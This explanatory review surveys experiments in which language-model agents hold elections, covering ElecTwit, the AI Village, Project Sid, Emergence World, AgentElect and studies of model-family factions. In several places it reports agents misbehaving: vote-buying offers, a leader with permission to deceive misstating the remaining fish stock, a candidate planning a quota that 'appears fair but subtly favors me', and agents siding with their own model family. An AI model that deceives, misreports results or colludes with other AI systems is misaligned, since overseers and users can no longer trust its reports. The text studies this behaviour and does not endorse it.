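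In six simulations with the same set of voters, Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of the races it entered, GPT-4.1-mini won two of four and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost all four. In six simulations with different randomly generated backgrounds (one simulation belongs to both sets), Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini won two each and tied twice. Bao suggests that Gemini won partly because it is more capable, but says it could be chance. Given the even split in the second set, chance or something about the first set of voters seems a more likely explanation for Gemini's wins over GPT-4.1-mini. Sending more messages may also have helped. Gemini's messages received the most persuasion labels and Claude's messages as a candidate received the fewest, and Bao thinks the number of labels mainly reflects how active a model was.

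The voters' own politics hardly seemed to matter. For most models, the average similarity between voters and the candidates they chose was close to zero, although the candidates were near opposites. Bao says more simulations are needed to settle this. In Storhampton, by contrast, one sentence about jobs gave Bill a lead that lasted all day. This may be because a model can apply such a sentence directly to the choice between two candidates, but has to infer what a score of −60 on "Environmental Approach" implies. If so, a plainly worded belief about the issue at hand moves voter agents most, and experimenters usually write that belief themselves.

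### What counts as a promise

Bill's and Bradley's platforms state goals but no amounts or dates. If Bill won and cut one factory's taxes by 1%, it would be hard to say whether he had kept his word. He would clearly have broken it only if he gave no tax breaks at all. A promise to create jobs is even harder to judge, because a mayor doesn't control how many people local firms hire. The researchers also wrote both platforms, so a mayor who carried one out might just be a model following its prompt.

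Alice and Bob have general stances rather than pledges. For example, Bob "supports replacing outdated systems with new technology", but his persona doesn't specify which systems he would replace or when. The action ratings in Riverbend measure whether a candidate behaves in character during the campaign, so a candidate could get a perfect score without committing to anything.

Much of the campaigning in ElecTwit was just as vague. One message praised a candidate who "has a plan to regulate local markets responsibly without stifling growth", and another objected that rules had to be strong and not just "responsible". But some agents began to demand "ink", by which Bao thinks they meant signed policy documents. "No ink, no vote" became a slogan, and eventually most messages were about ink. One agent demanded a plan for a 500-mile wall, a "5% GDP blueprint" and a veto on green taxes. Another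 insisted that Jessica, a candidate, had already provided ink on the morning of day 2. A third called her ink meaningless without document IDs.

These demands are the most specific commitments in any of these campaigns, and they came from agents asking for promises, not from candidates offering them. The experiment's setup may explain part of this. The prompts stressed that agents had to give the correct ID whenever they replied to or liked a message, which may be where the interest in document IDs came from, and a shared feed would help any slogan spread. Voters may also have learned for themselves to distrust campaign talk, but Bao doesn't trace how the interest in IDs began.

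Candidates also couldn't sign a document on the platform. Agents could only post, reply, like and vote, so a candidate could offer nothing more binding than another message. Even a signed pledge to veto green taxes can't be kept or broken in a simulation that stops at polling day, before the winner takes office.

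## What happens when agents in a long-running world vote among themselves?

Some worlds keep running after a vote, and the result changes what happens next. The agents in them also have other work to do, such as writing software or earning enough energy to stay alive. Agents in the AI Village elected a leader, while those in Project Sid and Emergence World voted mostly on rules.

### The AI Village elects a leader

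The AI Village is a shared workspace, not a simulated town. Its members are language models from several companies, identified by their own names, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes each as having its own virtual computer and memory files, and communicating with the others through a group chat, email and Google Docs. AI Digest, the research project that runs the Village, gives them open-ended goals. Earlier goals included raising money for charity and running competing online shops.

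On January 5, 2026, Adam, one of the organizers, announced a new goal: "Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!" As in Smallville, the idea of an election came from people. But this time the winner would have some real power, since the other agents would spend their working hours on the goal it chose.

AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* describes the week in a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. Several Claude and Gemini models proposed candidate platforms and voting procedures. GPT-5 drew up a timetable and planned to use an online form as the ballot, but nobody published the form. Fifty minutes after the 10:35 deadline, the agents gave up on it and voted in the chat.

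The agents used approval voting, in which each voter can approve any number of candidates and the one with the most approvals wins. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek won a quick runoff with seven votes. One rival got one vote and the other got none.

Eight agents voted in the runoff and nine in another vote later that week, so probably almost every voter had approved all three candidates. Approval voting produces a winner only if some voters withhold approval from someone, and these voters rarely did. When they had to choose one candidate in the runoff, seven of the eight chose DeepSeek. They may have preferred DeepSeek all along. But if they also held the runoff in the open chat, later voters could see the earlier votes, and some may have voted for whoever was ahead.

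DeepSeek chose to build an interactive fiction game. The next day, the system still displayed the instruction to elect a leader, and some agents wondered whether they had to vote again. GPT-5.1 ruled that the leader's term was a week, not a day, and the agents went back to work. The game needed four rounds of repairs, partly because some repairs caused new faults, and the agents published it about half an hour before their deadline.

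On Friday, the agents voted again and re-elected DeepSeek by nine votes to none. Even its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, voted for DeepSeek. For its second goal, DeepSeek chose a knowledge base about the Village. The team compiled 40 entries but couldn't get the finished file off DeepSeek's computer before the day ended.

We can't tell whether DeepSeek followed its campaign platform. The summary mentions platforms but not what any candidate promised, so there is nothing to compare with the game or the knowledge base. We know only that DeepSeek chose a goal, which was the purpose of the office.

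This election technically belongs to the highest of the four grades because it had a second vote that the incumbent could have lost, but it is a poor test of accountability. The office paid nothing, so DeepSeek had little to lose. The voters may have rewarded it for getting the game published, or they may have just confirmed whoever was already in charge. We can't tell which from one vote after one fairly successful project.

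### A vote on taxes in Project Sid

An older experiment, *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), measured the effects of a vote much more carefully. It put large groups of agents in the video game Minecraft. Its study of collective rules used 25 constituents, three influencers who campaigned about taxes, and an election manager who ran the vote from a remote location.

Each simulation lasted 20 minutes. The constitution required agents to put 20% of the items they carried into a community chest at each tax season, which came every two minutes. After five minutes, the constituents and influencers gave their opinions of the constitution. The election manager turned these into proposed amendments, and the constituents voted on them at seven minutes. At ten minutes, all agents received the amended constitution, and five more tax seasons followed.

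The agents voted on a rule rather than on candidates, and the researchers appointed the election manager. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents keep promises or judge incumbents. But it does test whether agents change their behavior because of the result, which every consequential election depends on.

In one simulation with anti-tax influencers, the amended constitution lowered the tax rate to between 5% and 10%, and the average payment fell from 20% to 9%. When the influencers favored taxes, constituents paid more after the constitution was amended. There were four simulations with each type of influencer.

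In a control run, the influencers campaigned as before, but the constitution stayed the same whatever the agents wanted. Payments didn't change. This is good evidence that constituents were responding to the new rule, since hearing three agents complain about taxes for 20 minutes wasn't enough to make them pay less. Constituents also paid without any police enforcing the tax, although an agent that receives a written rule and then a signal to pay may just be following instructions, as language models are trained to do.

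It is less clear that the vote expressed what the constituents wanted. The researchers wrote into one anti-tax influencer's persona that the rate "should be around 5-10%", the same range as in the amended constitution, so they had in effect written the winning proposal themselves. They also prompted each constituent to look at the proposed amendments "and vote for them", before asking for a yes, no or abstention on each. They probably meant "vote on them", but a model could take the wording as a hint to vote yes. Ahn and colleagues report how much tax the agents paid but don't give the vote counts for each amendment, so we don't know whether these votes were close.

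Language models also processed the official results. One received the outcome for each amendment and had to return the text of those that had passed, and another then rewrote the constitution to match. An error at either step could have changed the law without a vote. Ordinary software could have done the first step without that risk.

### Fifty-eight proposals in the Claude town

Emergence World is closer to an ordinary town. Emergence AI, the company behind it, ran five copies for 15 days each, with ten agents per town. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Agents could propose new rules at the town hall, and a successful proposal could move resources, amend the constitution or delete an agent.

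In May 2026, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* reported that agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and that 98% of those votes were in favor. The company called this a "rubber-stamp dynamic". For the Gemini town, it reported only that agreement fell within the range the researchers had defined as healthy, 55% to 85%.

The voting rule affects how to read the 98%. In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a proposal passed as soon as 70% of all agents supported it, with the proposer automatically counted as a supporter. In a town of ten, it therefore passed once six others had voted for it. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so voting usually ended around the sixth vote. Up to three agents could have opposed a proposal but reached the town hall too late to vote.

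That can't be the whole explanation, because the same rule applied in the Gemini town, where more agents voted no. Defeating a proposal took four no votes, and only about seven of the Claude town's 332 votes were no, so its agents can have voted down at most one or two proposals.

The two accounts differ on the remaining towns. The company's report puts the Grok and mixed towns in the healthy range and calls the Claude town the most active. In the paper, the mixed town had the most votes and an approval rate near the 55% boundary, while agents in the Grok town approved most of their few proposals before they all died. Nobody in the GPT-5-mini town voted, although proposals were waiting and the constitution made voting a duty. All the numbers come from one run per town, and Akkil and colleagues say figures varied between runs.

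Neither account describes agents electing anyone to office. The researchers assigned the agents' roles, such as "Conflict Mediator" and "Resource Strategist", and gave every town the same set. A language model called the Town Hall Administrator carried out successful proposals, and residents could neither see it nor vote for it. The nearest thing to a contest between agents was a regular vote on who should get a grant of credits, which gave the winner income but no authority. Agents presented their recent achievements, and their peers voted for a recipient or could choose nobody.

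Agents could also vote to remove one another. Emergence AI describes an agent called Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Mira held no office, so the vote was closer to banishment than a recall election.

Because votes had consequences, some agents tried to buy them. Agents in the Grok town alone made about 25 explicit offers. Akkil and colleagues checked such offers in all five towns against payment and voting records and could confirm only two deals. In the first, two agents voted for each other's proposals. In the second, an agent took credits for its vote but later returned them and publicly rejected the deal. One agent's persona included instructions to lobby others before votes and use its resources to "build loyalty", so at least some of this bargaining was to be expected.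 In the mixed town, 37 hours after a proposal was rejected, an agent that had voted on it announced that it had passed.

### Agreement, or a habit of saying yes?

Near-unanimous voting is a problem for studying elections. Suppose ten agents vote on whether to keep an incumbent, and each has a 98% chance of voting yes regardless of how the incumbent has performed. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five vote no is less than one in a million. An incumbent who took everything would still almost certainly stay in office, so the vote gives the incumbent no reason to hold back.

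A contest between two candidates is different, because a voter can't say yes to both. Agents that would accept either one still have to choose, and they might do so based on who spoke first, whose name comes first in the prompt or who already has more votes. The result could easily be a landslide from which we learn very little about the candidates. Something close to this may have happened in the AI Village, where the result was a three-way tie when agents could approve everyone and 7–1–0 when they couldn't.

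The agents may simply agree with one another. Ten copies of one model are likely to judge a proposal similarly, and in Emergence World they could comment on a proposal while its author revised it, so some objections may have disappeared before the vote. The lower approval rate in the mixed town fits this explanation. The Gemini town fits less well, since its agents also shared a model but disagreed more.

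The other explanation is that some models tend to approve whatever is put in front of them, as Isabella did with other characters' plans for her party in Smallville. The Emergence World prompts provide some evidence for this, because they were written to discourage automatic approval. Every agent had instructions to weigh the pros and cons and "not simply vote 'for' everything". The Conflict Mediator's persona described complacency as the enemy and included an instruction to force the issue when others agreed too easily. The Community Anchor was supposed to ask whether the town should do something as well as whether it could. Seven or so votes against is remarkably few for a group of ten voters that included these two characters.

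In spring 2026, agents in the AI Village trained their own leader by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They could vote this leader out at any time, but they never did. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5 External Memory System (Exomemory)*, the leader gave orders such as "NO pausing, NO searching, NO standing by" during its week in charge. The organizers' *AIs finetune their own leader* attributes its survival to the agents' "consensus tendencies" and suggests that it also drove them too fast to reflect on how it was leading.

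Lack of time probably isn't the main reason the agents kept their leader. When it ran out of credits one afternoon, the others spent the break reviewing each other's code and didn't discuss replacing it. They also had little cause to remove it. The team had trained it to be a decisive manager, and under its direction they finished a working dashboard of the Village's activity. They might not have kept a bad leader.

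A lopsided vote to remove someone doesn't rule out a habit of saying yes either. In *15 AI Agents Lived Together for 30 Days. One Got Voted Out*, Vermeulen describes Millbrook, a simulated town that elected a community leader by 13 votes to 2 and voted out its corrupt landlord by 14 to 1. This is weak evidence because it comes from a hobby project for a programming challenge. And if the agents were asked whether to accept a proposal to remove the landlord, an agent that habitually says yes would have voted to remove him too.

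A better way to separate the two explanations is to put opposite proposals to the same kind of voters in separate runs. Voters who judge proposals on their merits should accept one and reject the other. Project Sid came close to this test. Its 25 voters adopted lower taxes when three influencers campaigned against taxes, and higher taxes when three campaigned for them. If three campaigners can get voters to approve either of two opposite policies, approval is better evidence of who campaigned than of which policy suited the voters, even though persuasion is a normal part of politics and the two groups had heard different arguments.

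## Whom do agents elect, and is the group better off for it?

The votes in Project Sid and Emergence World mostly concerned rules, and the AI Village had no leaderless team for comparison. Researchers need to run similar groups with and without elections to learn whether electing a leader helps. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. They compared AgentElect, a simulated fishing village that elects a leader every month, with villages that had a permanent leader or none. The agents mostly elected candidates who cared about the group. Elected groups caught 55.4% more fish than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer.

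These figures compare having an elected leader with having no leader, so they don't show that the voting itself helped. The study's other results suggest that voting contributed much less than having a leader did.

### A month at the lake

AgentElect extends GovSim, an earlier simulation of a common-pool resource. The agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, and each agent's goal is to earn as much as possible over many months. Every month, each agent can catch up to 100 tons and earns $1,000 per ton. The remaining fish then multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's capacity. A run ends after six months, or earlier if the stock falls below about 5 tons.

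Four agents are always the candidates, and only the others vote. The usual group has eight agents, so four voters choose among four candidates.

At the start of the month, each candidate writes an agenda that covers its principles for sustainable fishing, how it will set quotas and how it will enforce them. The voters read the agendas in random order, then each votes for one candidate and gives a reason. The candidate with the most votes wins, and the program breaks ties at random. All eight agents, including the losing candidates, then decide in private how much to catch.

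Only the leader sees the true figures for each agent's catch and the remaining stock. It writes a report for the others and opens a discussion of up to 50 messages. Each agent then records what to remember for the next month.

An elected leader in AgentElect can't cap anyone's catch or punish anyone, and can only set the agenda, report the figures and try to persuade. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, points out that no vote authorizes a binding action, because each agent still chooses its own harvest. Leaders are also unpaid, so the threat of removal is weak. If elections help these groups, it is probably because voters pick better leaders.

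### Four types of candidate

Each candidate's persona includes a social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much someone values other people's payoffs compared with their own. Researchers express it as an angle. At 0 degrees, an agent cares only about its own payoff. At 45 degrees, it gives equal weight to its own payoff and the average payoff of the others, and at 90 degrees it cares only about theirs. An agent with a negative angle wants the others to do badly. There are four types:

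- Altruistic candidates (57 to 90 degrees) will sacrifice their own catch to help others.
- Prosocial candidates (22 to 57 degrees) want everyone to do well, including themselves, or want a fair division.
- Individualistic candidates (−12 to 22 degrees) care about their own catch and are largely indifferent to the rest.
- Competitive candidates (−45 to −12 degrees) want a large catch and also want to beat the others.

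The voters have neutral personas. A "balanced" group has one candidate of each type. A group that leans altruistic has a second prosocial candidate in place of the competitive one, and a group that leans competitive has a second individualist in place of the altruist.

Faulkner and colleagues also varied one sentence in every agent's prompt. In the honest version, they told agents to be "honest and explicit" about their reasoning. In the deceptive version, they permitted lying but didn't require it, telling agents to feel free to conceal some of their reasoning or "to manipulate information presented publicly".

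They ran each setting ten times with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is a current model, and repeated the GPT-4.1 runs with 20 agents, for a total of 640 simulations.

### How much can each agent safely catch?

Suppose the lake holds S tons, its capacity is M, the growth factor is ρ and there are k agents. If each catches h tons, S − kh tons remain, and these grow to ρ(S − kh). The safe catch is the largest one that still lets the lake refill, so we set ρ(S − kh) equal to M and solve for h:

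h = (Sρ − M) / (kρ)

With a full lake, average growth of 2 and eight agents, the safe catch is (200 − 100) / 16 = 6.25 tons each. The group takes 50 tons and the remaining 50 double, refilling the lake. With 20 agents, the safe catch is only 2.5 tons each.

Growth is random, so taking 6.25 tons each isn't safe every month. If everyone takes that much and the fish multiply by only 1.2, the lake starts the next month with 60 tons. For average growth to refill the lake, the agents could then take only (120 − 100) / 16 = 1.25 tons each. A good leader has to propose a much smaller quota after a bad month, and the others have to accept it.

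The study measures social welfare as the total catch over the whole run. A group that empties the lake in the first month scores 100, while one that took 50 tons every month at constant growth of 2 would score 300.

### What the groups caught

With GPT-4o and honest prompts, elected groups caught 178.55 tons on average. Groups with a fixed leader caught 167.20 and leaderless groups 118.09. The table gives the total catch for every model and prompt, and how many of the six months the elected and leaderless groups survived. The column for fixed leaders averages over all four types, and the next column covers prosocial leaders alone.

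| Model, agents, prompt | Elected | Fixed leader | Fixed prosocial | No leader | Months, elected | Months, no leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 179 | 167 | 221 | 118 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, 8, deceptive | 168 | 153 | 197 | 118 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 178 | 151 | 173 | 153 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, deceptive | 133 | 122 | 166 | 127 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 161 | 131 | 173 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
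| GPT-4.1, 20, deceptive | 134 | 118 | 135 | 100 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, honest | 213 | 190 | 224 | 114 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, deceptive | 206 | 166 | 211 | 129 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

The paper's reported gains over leaderless groups, 55.4% in total catch and 128.6% in survival time, don't match these results. Each row covers the same number of runs, so a plain average over the rows should reproduce the reported figures. Instead, the average gain is about 43% in total catch and 58% in survival time. Both gains are still large, but the one in survival time is less than half the reported figure.

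Leadership mattered most in the larger groups. Groups of 20 agents without a leader emptied the lake in the first month of every run, while those with an elected leader and honest prompts lasted 5.6 months on average.

With Gemini, by contrast, leaderless groups given honest prompts already survived 5.9 of the six months, slightly longer than elected groups. But they caught only 114 tons, barely more than a group would catch by emptying the lake at once. They may have fished too little, or caught a lot early on and then kept fishing a nearly empty lake. Electing a leader didn't help these groups survive longer, but it almost doubled their catch.

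Permission to deceive lowered the catch of elected groups in every case. The effect was small for GPT-4o and Gemini but large for GPT-4.1. With eight GPT-4.1 agents and prompts that allowed deception, elected groups did barely better than leaderless ones and lasted no longer.

A group can also be too careful. With GPT-4.1 and honest prompts, all the eight-agent groups that leaned altruistic survived, but they caught only 122 tons, or about 2.5 tons per agent each month. Groups that leaned competitive caught 218 tons, although some collapsed. So a lake that lasts doesn't mean the group did well, and the most self-sacrificing leader isn't necessarily the best for the others' income.

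### How much of the gain comes from voting?

Groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than groups that elected their leaders in seven of the eight rows, and the one exception was close. With GPT-4o and honest prompts, groups with a permanent prosocial leader caught 220.62 tons, compared with 178.55 tons for groups with elected leaders.

Groups with elected leaders caught more than the average group with a fixed leader, largely because that average includes groups with competitive leaders. Under a fixed competitive leader, GPT-4o groups caught 101.20 tons and nearly always collapsed in the first month. Without these groups, the average for fixed leaders rises from 167 to 189 tons, which is more than the elected groups caught.

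Villagers may not know in advance which candidate is prosocial, so elections should also be compared with choosing a permanent leader by lot. The average over the four fixed types is roughly what a village could expect from such a lottery. With GPT-4o and honest prompts, that average was 167 tons, while the balanced groups, whose voters chose among the same four types, caught 179. The difference is well within the uncertainty of ±22 tons on the balanced groups' result. But the balanced groups were ahead in all eight rows, by about 17% on average, so elections probably did beat a random appointment. Faulkner and colleagues similarly say that elections reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad leader.

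A more serious problem with the comparison is that every elected group contains four candidates with special personas, while a group with a fixed leader contains one and a leaderless group has none. These candidates also fish. In balanced GPT-4o groups with honest prompts, altruistic and prosocial candidates each took about 4.7 tons a month, well below the safe catch of 6.25, while individualists took 7.3 and competitive candidates 11.5.

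The extra candidates could therefore help or hurt the group. A group that leans altruistic has three candidates who limit their catch, which protects the lake whoever wins. A balanced group has a competitive member who keeps overfishing after losing the election, whereas a group with a fixed prosocial leader has seven neutral members. The extra candidates also made catches less equal. On a scale where 1 means that everyone caught the same amount, elected GPT-4o groups scored 0.79 and groups with a fixed prosocial leader scored 0.97.

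The losing candidates also kept talking. The researchers measured influence by counting how often other agents mentioned a candidate by name or chose it as the next speaker. In balanced groups, prosocial and competitive candidates didn't differ significantly on this measure. In groups that leaned competitive, individualists scored higher than prosocial candidates on a version that gives more weight to mentions by prominent agents. The paper calls such losers "influential outsiders". But reprimands also count as mentions, so Jack and Emma gained influence by this measure when a leader called Kate asked them to explain why they had caught so much.

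A better control, which the study lacks, would keep the same four candidates and choose the leader at random each month. If those groups did as well as groups with elected leaders, the benefit would come from having a leader or from the mix of personas, not from voting.

Having a leader helps because the neutral voters overfish when left alone, at least with the GPT models. Even under a fixed competitive GPT-4o leader, who took about 35 tons, the other seven must have taken more than 8 tons each to empty the lake as fast as they did. A leader who proposes a low number gives everyone something to agree on, and in the sample discussions the others often repeated the leader's proposed quota almost word for word.

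Rehm tested a stronger form of self-government in a similar fishery, where agents wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them, and the simulation enforced those that passed. With plenty of fish, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, voting on laws hardly helped, and 97.5% of the groups still failed. Since even binding votes don't reliably keep groups from failing, it would be surprising if electing a leader without powers did.

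### Did voters reward results or agendas?

The voters clearly preferred candidates who cared about the group. In balanced groups, altruistic and prosocial candidates got three to four votes a month, while competitive candidates often got none. GPT-4.1 voters favored prosocial candidates at first and gave altruists more support later. The main exception was Gemini, where individualists were sometimes in contention, especially with deceptive prompts.

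This preference may not be right in every setting. Faulkner and colleagues note that Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) found in a simulation called Port of Mars that less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping a colony alive, perhaps because they were better at pressing others to contribute. A restrained leader makes more sense at the lake, where the main danger is that agents take too much.

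The researchers also found a correlation of about 0.85 between vote share and the lake's survival, and took it as a sign of "Voter Rationality". The voters did choose well, but the correlation doesn't show how. They could have looked at last month's catches and rewarded the candidate who held back, or ignored the past and picked the most considerate agenda.

The published examples suggest that agents vote on the candidates' agendas. In one balanced election, three voters chose Julia, the altruist, saying her plan was more structured or detailed, and the fourth chose Kate, the prosocial candidate, citing her emphasis on transparency. Their explanations were long, but none mentioned what any candidate had caught or how the lake had fared under a previous leader.

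The choice was also easy, because the selfish candidates wrote openly selfish agendas. An individualist with the honest prompt planned to "create divisions among the other fishermen" and secure a larger share. Another, with the deceptive prompt, listed "Establish a quota system that appears fair but subtly favors me" as its first step. Its persona included an instruction to keep its social value angle private, and it did leave out the number.

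The prompt may have caused some of this strange candor. Candidates had to think step by step and write their agenda in the same answer, so private plans could easily end up in the public text. A harder test would have selfish candidates campaign like prosocial ones, as a selfish human politician presumably would, so that voters could identify them only by their record.

Voters had some access to the candidates' records, since their prompts included the latest available harvest information and ten memories, which could cover past leaders, agendas and discussions. But each candidate's persona stayed the same for the whole run. An altruist who limited its catch in March also wrote a generous agenda in April, and a competitive candidate who overfished also promised itself a large quota. So voters who cared only about records would usually vote the same way as voters who cared only about agendas.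 The correlation with survival is also hard to interpret, because the persona shapes both the agenda that wins votes and the behavior that preserves the lake.

The altruists' gains in later elections may reflect which villages survive rather than voters learning from experience. A village holds a fourth or fifth election only if its lake has survived, and lakes survive more often in villages where voters favor restraint. The altruists' share could therefore rise even if no voter changed its mind. Comparing early and late votes within the surviving villages would help to rule this out.

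One could separate the two explanations by swapping the agendas before an election, so that the candidate who overfished last month presents the prosocial plan. Voters who then choose that candidate are voting prospectively, based on the agenda, while those who still choose the candidate who did not overfish are voting retrospectively, based on past conduct.

Rehm's experiment with laws gives some reason to expect that the text would win. Voters saw a preview of each law's effects. A law that removed a member of the group passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, but 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview therefore showed no effects. Showing voters the full code didn't close the gap, although most could describe the removal in their own words. The agents evidently reacted strongly to what the ballot spelled out, though they were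 voting on laws, not leaders.

### Leaders who misreported or gave way

The leader could easily lie in the report, since nobody else sees the true figures when the discussion begins. The study's appendix shows three reports next to the true catches. In all three, the leader listed every agent's catch correctly, even though two of the leaders had permission to deceive.

One of them, a competitive leader, nevertheless reported that 56 tons of fish remained when the lake was empty. The agents had asked for a total of 144 tons from a lake that held 100. The leader doubled the 100 tons before subtracting the 144. Faulkner and colleagues describe this as an attempt to assure the group falsely that it had not emptied the lake. They may be right, but the leader did not hide the individual catches, which anyone could add up, so it could also have been a mistake about whether the fish reproduce before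 or after the harvest.

The voters could not remove this leader, because an empty lake ends the simulation before another election. For the same reason, voters in AgentElect generally cannot respond to the worst failures. In a milder case, they could later discover that a leader had lied, because agents see the size of the stock at the start of each month and past catches eventually become available. The appendix has no example of voters catching a leader in a lie and then voting it out.

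The closest case to a broken agenda was a compromise. In one discussion, the altruistic leader Julia proposed a quota of 4.1 tons each. Jack, an individualist who had caught 20 tons the month before, asked for 6, and Emma and three of the four voters supported him. Julia raised her proposal to 5 tons and then to 5.5. Altruists' agendas promised quotas calculated from the state of the lake, but Julia reached this one by bargaining. The voters had little reason to punish her, since she gave them most of what they had asked for. A leader who needs those four votes next month has a good reason to give way, although nobody in the conversation mentioned the next election. Voters can therefore also push a careful leader toward overfishing.

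Many agendas also promised fines, suspensions or smaller quotas for agents who overfished, but a leader in AgentElect can't impose any of these. When Kate asked Jack about his catch of 10 tons, he said he would keep doing what was best for himself "as long as the rules are loose". The group then discussed stricter quotas and peer accountability.

### When agents know each other's model family

In AgentElect, all the agents in a group run on the same model and the candidates have different agendas. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) instead mixed models from different developers in their groups and gave the candidates no agendas, personas or records. They wanted to know whether agents would vote for candidates from their own model family if they knew which family each agent belonged to.

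The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of open-weight models, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In each round, every agent voted for a leader, possibly itself, and sent a message to two others. Agents saw only the messages addressed to them. An agent needed at least 75% of the votes to win, or seven in a group of nine. If nobody won within 20 rounds, the group failed. According to the prompt, the leader would speak to humans on the group's behalf, but no agent gained anything from having a leader of its own family.

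The agents saw no family labels in one version, true labels in another, and shuffled labels in a third. With shuffled labels, a Qwen model might be told it was a GPT model. The researchers ran each version 50 times for each group size and mix of families.

To detect factions, the researchers checked how often an agent's next vote matched the vote of someone who had just written to it. A program then sorted the agents into clusters that tended to agree, which the researchers compared with the families. The score for this match is about 0 if clusters and families are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. It was between 0.02 and 0.08 without labels and between 0.24 and 0.53 with true labels.

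When the labels were shuffled, the agents split mainly by the families they had been told about (scores between 0.18 and 0.35) and much less by their real ones. They also split when the researchers replaced the family names with colors such as teal and coral. So the factions don't come from models recognizing their own writing style or from the reputation of a name like GPT.

In the 12-agent elections, about 60% of messages mentioned a model family when agents had true labels, and none did without labels. In one run with shuffled labels, a Qwen model labeled GPT wrote: "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence." It then switched its vote to another agent labeled GPT. A third agent, a Qwen model labeled Nemotron, objected to this appeal to lineage and offered itself as a neutral alternative.

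True labels made elections slower and less likely to produce a leader. In groups of 12, the average number of rounds rose from 7.2 to 10.5, and the share of groups that elected a leader fell from 99% to 86%. In groups of 25, that share fell from 99% to 84%. The 75% rule probably explains much of this, since no family was large enough to win alone. Under plurality voting, as in AgentElect, a faction could win without persuading anyone else, so the election would be quick, but the largest family might hold the office.

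Agents may have voted by label because they had nothing else to go on. If candidates differ only in their labels, this is a reasonable way to coordinate, even though unlabeled groups agreed faster. Del Giudice and colleagues partly address this possibility with another experiment, in which the group had to answer a difficult science question and the elected leader's answer counted for everyone. Agents could now judge candidates by their answers, but factions still formed. With labels, the share of questions on which the group elected a leader with the right answer fell from 82% to 75% with nine agents and from 72% to 64% with twelve.

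In one of these runs, a Qwen agent with the right answer voted for a second Qwen agent with a wrong one, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. In the next round, the first agent adopted the wrong answer too. The group elected the second agent and got the question wrong.

A separate experiment found that labels affect whose answers models accept. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven other agents. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the agents were unlabeled, but only 6.9% of the time when they were labeled as a different model family. Models followed agents labeled as their own family slightly more often than unlabeled ones, but this difference could be due to chance. Telling the models to reason step by step removed most of the effect of labels. In the leader elections, factions formed even though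 some agents wrote thousands of words of reasoning before voting, perhaps because there was no correct choice of leader for them to find.

Seyedin and colleagues also told agents in mixed groups which model family each player belonged to, and found that it made no difference. This seems to contradict the findings above, but their mixed groups had five agents from five different families. No agent could vote for another from its own family, so the kind of faction that Del Giudice and colleagues found could not form.

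Their agents also played many rounds together, so they had seen how the others behaved. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), models favored their own group mainly when they had seen its members do the same, and stopped when they had seen the group treat everyone equally. What a model knew about an individual's past conduct could override the group label. If this carries over to elections, voters should rely less on labels once candidates have a record in office, but it's untested whether a good record would win votes from another family.

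## Do elected agents keep their promises, and do voters remove those who fail?

Leaders in AgentElect can only persuade. But in August 2026, Seyedin and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Game, in which the elected agent can take tokens from the others or give them extra. The leader earns a salary in some versions and faces a new election every five rounds. The game is the fullest test so far of whether elected agents keep their word and whether voters remove those who don't.

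The agents kept most of their promises about how much they would contribute to the group, but broke most of the deals they made over votes. They almost never replaced a manager, and the researchers conclude that elections among agents don't correct bad leadership. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because many managers were doing well and the study doesn't compare how voters treated good and bad ones.

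### What the manager can do

Five agents play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and privately decides how many to put into a pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the five. If an agent contributes c tokens and the whole group contributes C, that agent earns

20 − c + 1.6C / 5, or 20 − c + 0.32C

An agent gets back 0.32 of each token it gives, while the group gets 1.6. If all five give everything, C is 100 and each earns 32, compared with 20 each if nobody gives anything. If one free-rider keeps its tokens while the other four give all of theirs, it earns 20 + 0.32 × 80 = 45.6 and the others earn 25.6 each. An agent earns 13.6 tokens more by free-riding than by giving everything, whatever the others do.

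The manager plays like everyone else but also sees how much each agent contributed, while the other agents, called workers, see only the total. In each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes three tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gives the target three.

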